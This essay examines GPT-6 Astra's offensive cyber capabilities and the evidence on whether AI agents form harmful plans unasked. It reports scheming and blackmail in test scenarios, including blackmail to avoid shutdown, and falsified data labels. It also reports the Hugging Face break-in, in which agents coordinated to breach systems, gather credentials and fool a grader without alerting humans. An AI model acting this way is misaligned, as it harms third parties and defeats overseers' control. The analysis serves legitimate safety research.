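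These are strong results, but OpenAI does not give a success rate. It describes the targets as "including" a browser and an operating system, so Astra may have failed on others that OpenAI does not mention.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, provides outside evidence with a clearer count of failures. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use current commercial software and hardware. Each has a goal that testers can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Some require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one.

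| Test | The model's task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's successor to ExploitBench | Exploit recently described flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, all but one of them zero-days | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Reach a set goal on a real product | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Carry out an operation with several stages | 27% | 59% |
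| Irregular's evasion tasks | Get past defenses unnoticed or unblocked | 51% | 52% |

Astra still failed most of the FrontierCyber challenges, and neither model solved any of the seven that Irregular had put in its top category, Elite. Below that level, Irregular's difficulty ratings predicted the models' results poorly. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Experts may therefore predict a model's abilities poorly if they rely on their sense of what is difficult for people.

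A real attacker often lacks the source code that OpenAI gave Astra, but that may not be much of an obstacle. In a test of working out how programs function without seeing their source code, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which Critical condition Astra meets

A model is Critical if it meets either of OpenAI's two conditions, one about zero-days and one about novel strategies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains Astra's rating in words that closely follow the zero-day condition, and nearly all the evidence OpenAI published also concerns zero-days. Astra can clearly find unknown flaws in important software and turn them into working attacks without human guidance.

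It is less clear that Astra can do this in "many hardened" systems, as the condition requires. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its tests, Astra did break into a browser, but one of the browser's main protections was switched off. OpenAI's experts, however, saw Astra defeat the official release of a browser. Both findings could be right if Irregular defines "fully hardened" more strictly, or if its tests gave Astra less time or computing power. Two hardened targets are few for a condition that requires "many", so OpenAI either read the word generously or relied partly on unpublished findings. Either would be justified as a precaution, given how quickly the scores were rising.

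OpenAI's expert-led tests hardly address the other condition, that the model devises a novel strategy from only a high-level goal. Breaking into a given browser takes a great deal of invention, but a person has already chosen the target, which is one of the main decisions in an attack. CyScenarioBench comes closer, since it tests planning, adapting and recovering from failure over a whole operation. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the benchmark's ten scenarios. But Irregular's published scores measure whether the operation succeeded and don't separately grade how novel the plan was.

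The question remained open in November with the GPT-6.2 models. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks and says they meet the Critical threshold, but does not say which of the two conditions they meet. The contents list of OpenAI's system card has a single heading for the evaluations behind that rating, so it does not separate the two conditions either.

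### A network with no planned way in

Government tests provide better evidence about whole operations. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through. AISI says that experts arranged the flaws in its earlier ranges into a sequence of attack steps. A model that completes such a range has shown that it can carry out a long attack, but it only had to discover a route that people had designed.

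Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. According to AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

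AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it has no planned route for attackers. Its designers considered how attackers might get in, and the design went through a security review, as a real company's might. A model therefore had to find a weakness that the designers had overlooked.

GPT-6.2 Astra devised its own cyberattacks successfully in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

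The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, had advised AISI on its harder ranges. The NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and wants organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the best public evidence that a model can devise an attack as well as carry one out. It stresses that the models worked without human help and found attack paths that nobody had planted for them. The models had a goal but no plan to follow, as in the fifth row of the cook's table.

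The evidence has some weaknesses. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on Zero Energy would be about 74% to 100%. But AISI tested only one network of this kind, and another might not contain a weakness that the model can find.

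An unplanned route isn't necessarily a novel strategy, either. The model could have combined familiar techniques in a familiar order and found the place where they worked. Several distinct routes would be better evidence of inventiveness than the same route in every run, which would mainly show how reliably the models can spot one mistake. Specialists could compare the routes with a catalog of known methods such as MITRE ATT&CK, but they would still have to decide how different a plan must be to count as novel.

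Models have also found unexpected routes through real systems. AISI reports that one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five independent steps, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers could understand the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

An attack can surprise a system's owners and do damage even if hackers have used every part of it elsewhere. There is now good evidence that a model can work out an attack route the owners didn't know existed, which is what matters most to them. The evidence that a model can invent a kind of attack that would surprise the whole field is much weaker.

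### From a test to a real attack

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, and the scores OpenAI published on September 1 reflect the access it gives approved users for defensive work. The public gets a more restricted product, and the difference can be very large. On one set of security requests, OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 with its safeguards completed 1.5%. The Astra results therefore indicate what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, so some still got past that layer of protection.

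Active defenders would also make an attack harder. Irregular's evasion tasks are the closest published measure of how well a model handles them, and Astra did no better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its large gains elsewhere. This may be partly because quick feedback is harder to get for evasion. A model can test on its own whether its code runs, but it needs a realistic copy of a target's defenses to test whether they would detect an attack.

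People also chose the targets in these tests, but that is a weak objection where misuse is concerned, because an attacker would choose a target too, and OpenAI's second condition allows a person to supply the goal. Defenders of the Critical rating can add that the people contributed very little beyond the target, which takes one sentence to name. The experts in OpenAI's assessments were not allowed to help, and the models in AISI's tests had no human help. The work that Astra did after it was given a target would normally require years of training.

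The reply is convincing for goals such as "get into this network", but less so for broader ones. Someone who wants to shut down a whole industry for a month has to decide which systems matter, in what order to attack them, and how to prevent a quick recovery. In the published tests, researchers mostly made these strategic decisions in advance.

OpenAI's planning for Astra includes three catastrophic scenarios, all much larger than a break-in: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems with consequences in the billions of dollars. Finding a flaw or entering a company network could be an early stage of any of these, but the attacker would also have to keep control while defenders respond, and overcome backups and manual controls. No program can check within seconds whether a model's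 plan for such an attack will work, and nobody can rehearse it thousands of times on the real target.

However, attackers may not need a new strategy to do serious damage. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because it can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

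These observations are good evidence of what attackers are doing but weak evidence of what the best models can do, because few attackers are likely to have had a model like Astra without safeguards. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

In the expected-harm formula, AI currently affects mostly the number of attempts and their chance of success. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. It also warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's concern in *Cyber chief* (2026) is again that AI will find and exploit long-standing weaknesses. An AI system could thus cause a catastrophe by carrying out a known plan against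 many poorly protected targets, before any model devises a new plan.

Defenders can use the same abilities. After the assessments, OpenAI had Astra write reports on the flaws it had found and write fixes for them. Horne noted that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But every organization that uses the software then has to install the fixes. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

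### Why the results do not carry over to biology

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry, so a model can be far more dangerous in one field than in another. To test for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of experiments, and it fell short of the threshold on all four tests. On one test, which concerned a well-studied human protein, its predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the laboratory measurements on average, against a threshold of 60%. The thresholds are preliminary and depend partly on a survey of 14 experts, so the exact size of the shortfall means little.

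When Astra's attack on a browser fails, Astra can use the browser's response to correct it. In biology, a model would have to judge ideas by its own predictions between experiments, and if those predictions are often wrong, it will discard good ideas along with bad ones.

A working cyberattack is also a piece of software, which anyone can copy perfectly and send anywhere almost for free. Somebody has to make a biological product again each time, which takes materials, equipment and some of the practical skill that written methods leave out. OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, who helped it define the main bottlenecks to reaching its Critical level in biology. These were creative ideas, novel designs, help with laboratory work, help with operations, and laboratory automation. Astra's success at finding software flaws is little evidence about the last three.

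Some skills carry over to biology, mainly to work done on a computer. In SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological AI tools, GPT-6 Astra without safeguards reached 83% of the original tools' performance, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. A model could run its code and measure the result in this test, much as it can when it attacks a program.

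## Do AI systems form harmful plans that nobody asked for?

GPT-6 Astra's computer security results show what a model can do when told to attack something. Whether models attack without being told to is a question of propensity, and the answer depends heavily on which part of the plan people supplied.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a cook to make a rival's customers ill, and the cook works out how. A second cook, asked only to win a baking contest, breaks into the judges' office to read the scoring rules. A third poisons the soup, although nobody asked for that and it doesn't help with the job.

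| What people supply | What the AI system supplies | Public evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful goal | The means | Strong in computer security, weak in biology |
| A harmless goal | Harmful means | Strong, from real systems as well as tests |
| No harmful goal, and no task that the harm would serve | The harmful goal itself | Weak, with a few ambiguous results in invented scenarios |

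The last two rows differ only in motive, which is hard to observe. Researchers mostly infer it from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), which can be incomplete.

### Blackmail in invented scenarios

Before 2026, the best-known evidence came from fictional scenarios that researchers wrote for the models. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers intended something else. Five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, schemed in at least one of six tests, for example by trying to switch off an oversight system. The instructions usually told the model to put its goal above everything else, though models occasionally schemed without that instruction.

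Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, had 16 models act as email assistants at invented companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The model had a harmless business goal that the shutdown would block, so blackmail was a harmful means to that goal. But some models also used blackmail when the only threat was their own replacement, which comes closer to acting on a goal of their own.

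Critics objected that the stories used in the tests suggested the answer. When a story includes an affair, a deadline and an email account, the next event is easy to predict, especially for a language model that has learned from many stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared such research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which attributed human abilities to apes on the basis of striking anecdotes.

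Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that putting the crucial facts side by side may have prompted the models to use them. Their best evidence against this was that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. A model that was playing along with its testers should blackmail more often when it thinks it is being tested. But a leading story can also influence a model that believes it. The experiments are good evidence that these models could choose blackmail under pressure, but they don't reliably show how often the models would do so in ordinary work.

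A more recent result is harder to explain by the scenario's storyline. Apollo Research, which also ran the 2024 experiments, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Nobody had asked for false labels, and they did not obviously serve the task, so this may be the recent result that comes closest to showing a model with a harmful goal of its own. But it does not establish why the models falsified the labels. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Astra also wrote about being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it did, so Apollo considers Astra's low rate of misbehavior weak evidence either way.

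### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models hack, and no researcher staged it. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent received a program with a specified flaw and instructions to use only that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

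Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

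METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how AI agents came to attack Hugging Face. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as an improvised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

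These numbers are hard to turn into a rate. Only a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the attack, but many of the others never had the opportunity. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though most of the 533 had gone looking for a way to cheat.

METR found that the main motive for the break-in was to learn how to fool a grader, though early reports, such as one from The Decoder, described it as an attempt to steal solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined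 the break-in during its busiest hour, and most had more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
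| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to learn about the scoring, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both the answer and how it was graded. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents got their flags. They could have submitted the ones they had and received full marks.

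The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

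The basic facts are well supported, because OpenAI and METR agree on them and Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part. It is less certain why the agents acted as they did. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. The investigators were also unable to question the research model, and the agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse.

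### Whether the agents devised a plan

The most obvious objection is that OpenAI had asked for exploits. It had switched off safeguards that normally restrict hacking and given the agents the task of breaking into software. An agent that then breaks into the wrong software has overstepped its instructions, but the idea of hacking hardly came from the agent.

This explains the choice of method better than it explains the willingness to break rules, which had already appeared in tasks that did not involve hacking. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task during training in May. The task depended on online files that the agent could not reach, and after long reasoning it tried to break into an internal service to get them. A few days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents for it.

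Nobody had suggested Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to pool their work, either. The agents divided the labor, appointed coordinators and worked in parallel on several ways to deceive the grader. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the rest. This is a clear case of devising an approach from a goal (the fifth row of the cook's table), even though the individual attack steps resembled what the test had asked for.

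The plan was unimpressive, since it rested on a false belief about the grading and many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help. No single agent devised the whole plan. It developed as each discovery prompted other agents to change direction. A harmful plan can evidently emerge from many small decisions, even when no agent set out to attack a company.

Whether the agents also formed a harmful goal is more debatable. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called the "collective". That looks like a new goal, but the collective's main aim was still to pass the test. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and that habit may have carried over. OpenAI found that training had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the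 research model. Its technical report describes the models' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test. The evidence fits that description better than a wish to harm Hugging Face, so the incident is a case of harmful means to a harmless goal.

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have behaved similarly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

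### What a test built after an incident can show

OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a honeypot test. It placed a realistic internal service next to the program that the agent was allowed to attack. The service was off limits, but an agent could steal the flag from it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference. Both models ran without the public product's safeguards.

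The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the July behavior recurs in about half of all runs when a model faces a similar task and temptation, so it was not a one-off.

Astra's result of zero attempts is harder to interpret. If a model makes no attempt in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. With zero attempts in 500 runs (an invented number), the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 120 agents out of 20,000, and in July a single agent's message was enough to start the board. Astra does seem much less inclined to seek out other agents. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's honeypot runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. But Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases, which would be 40 agents out of 20,000.

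A test modeled on an incident also checks for the failure that the developer has just been working to remove. OpenAI's alignment training after July focused on cheating, impossible tasks and instructions from other agents. If Astra's training covered these situations, its score shows that the training worked on them, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody has thought of. Tests less closely related to the incident are a better guide to that.

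| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Going after the off-limits service | 56% | 0% |
| Planted message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Apollo's research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Simulated office work | Any unauthorized or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI | Serious misbehavior that a user would object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

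Astra's failure rate fell on every test, but it reached zero only on the two that most resemble the July incident. On the coding tasks, the most realistic test, it only halved. This suggests that part of the improvement is specific to the incident. The result on Apollo's task suggests a broader improvement, since falsifying research data has little in common with the break-in and the rate still fell about 200-fold.

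The most informative comparison comes from AISI, whose results OpenAI published in Astra's system card. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra, which never touched the honeypot, did something quite similar in this test, which OpenAI had not designed.

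Clearer rules cut the rate 30-fold, but they are no guarantee. The agents in July also had clear instructions, though they ran on different models.

Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes pointed out real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it was rightly confident that nothing was real, the 12% would be weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that justifies an attack by calling its target simulated is dangerous whenever it is mistaken.

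The closest published measure of whether models pursue harmful goals of their own comes from the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI's highest severity level is for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it in any of the 54,218 tasks. By the same rule of thumb, such plans occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind, provided that the AI judge would recognize one. That is far from certain, because the judge relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than its predecessor's did.

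### Harm without a malicious user

Estimates of misuse start with the number of people who want to cause harm. If AI agents can cause it in the course of ordinary work, the sum needs another term:

Expected harm without a malicious user = number of agent runs × chance that a run turns harmful × harm per harmful run

Every legitimate use of AI adds to the number of runs, however few people have bad intentions. If Astra's rate of 0.063% on OpenAI's coding tasks held elsewhere, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious violations. OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from outside use, and most violations of this kind do little damage. In one, Astra extracted a secret key without permission to read messages it needed for debugging. The risk of a catastrophe depends on the rare, most harmful cases, and these rates provide almost no information about them.

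Agents are also less independent of one another than human attackers. Copies of the same model have the same tendencies, and in July they also shared discoveries. If each agent in a batch of 10,000 has a 0.01% chance of turning harmful, an average of one per batch will do so. But that average could mean one harmful agent in a typical batch, or 1,000 in one batch out of every thousand and none in the rest. The second possibility is far more dangerous if large groups can do what a single agent cannot. METR judged that the agents in July reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

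The chance that a run turns harmful also depends on the setup in which the model runs. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A rate measured in a bare test environment may therefore greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use, but it is still relevant to a company's own experiments and to anyone who runs a model without that setup.

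All of this harm counts as marginal risk if no person would otherwise have carried out the attack. It can also occur before a model is released, as the break-in did. OpenAI now treats unauthorized actions by a model as a route to severe harm separate from misuse, both in internal development and in released products. Estimates that start at a model's release and count only malicious users would have put the risk from the research model behind the break-in at zero.
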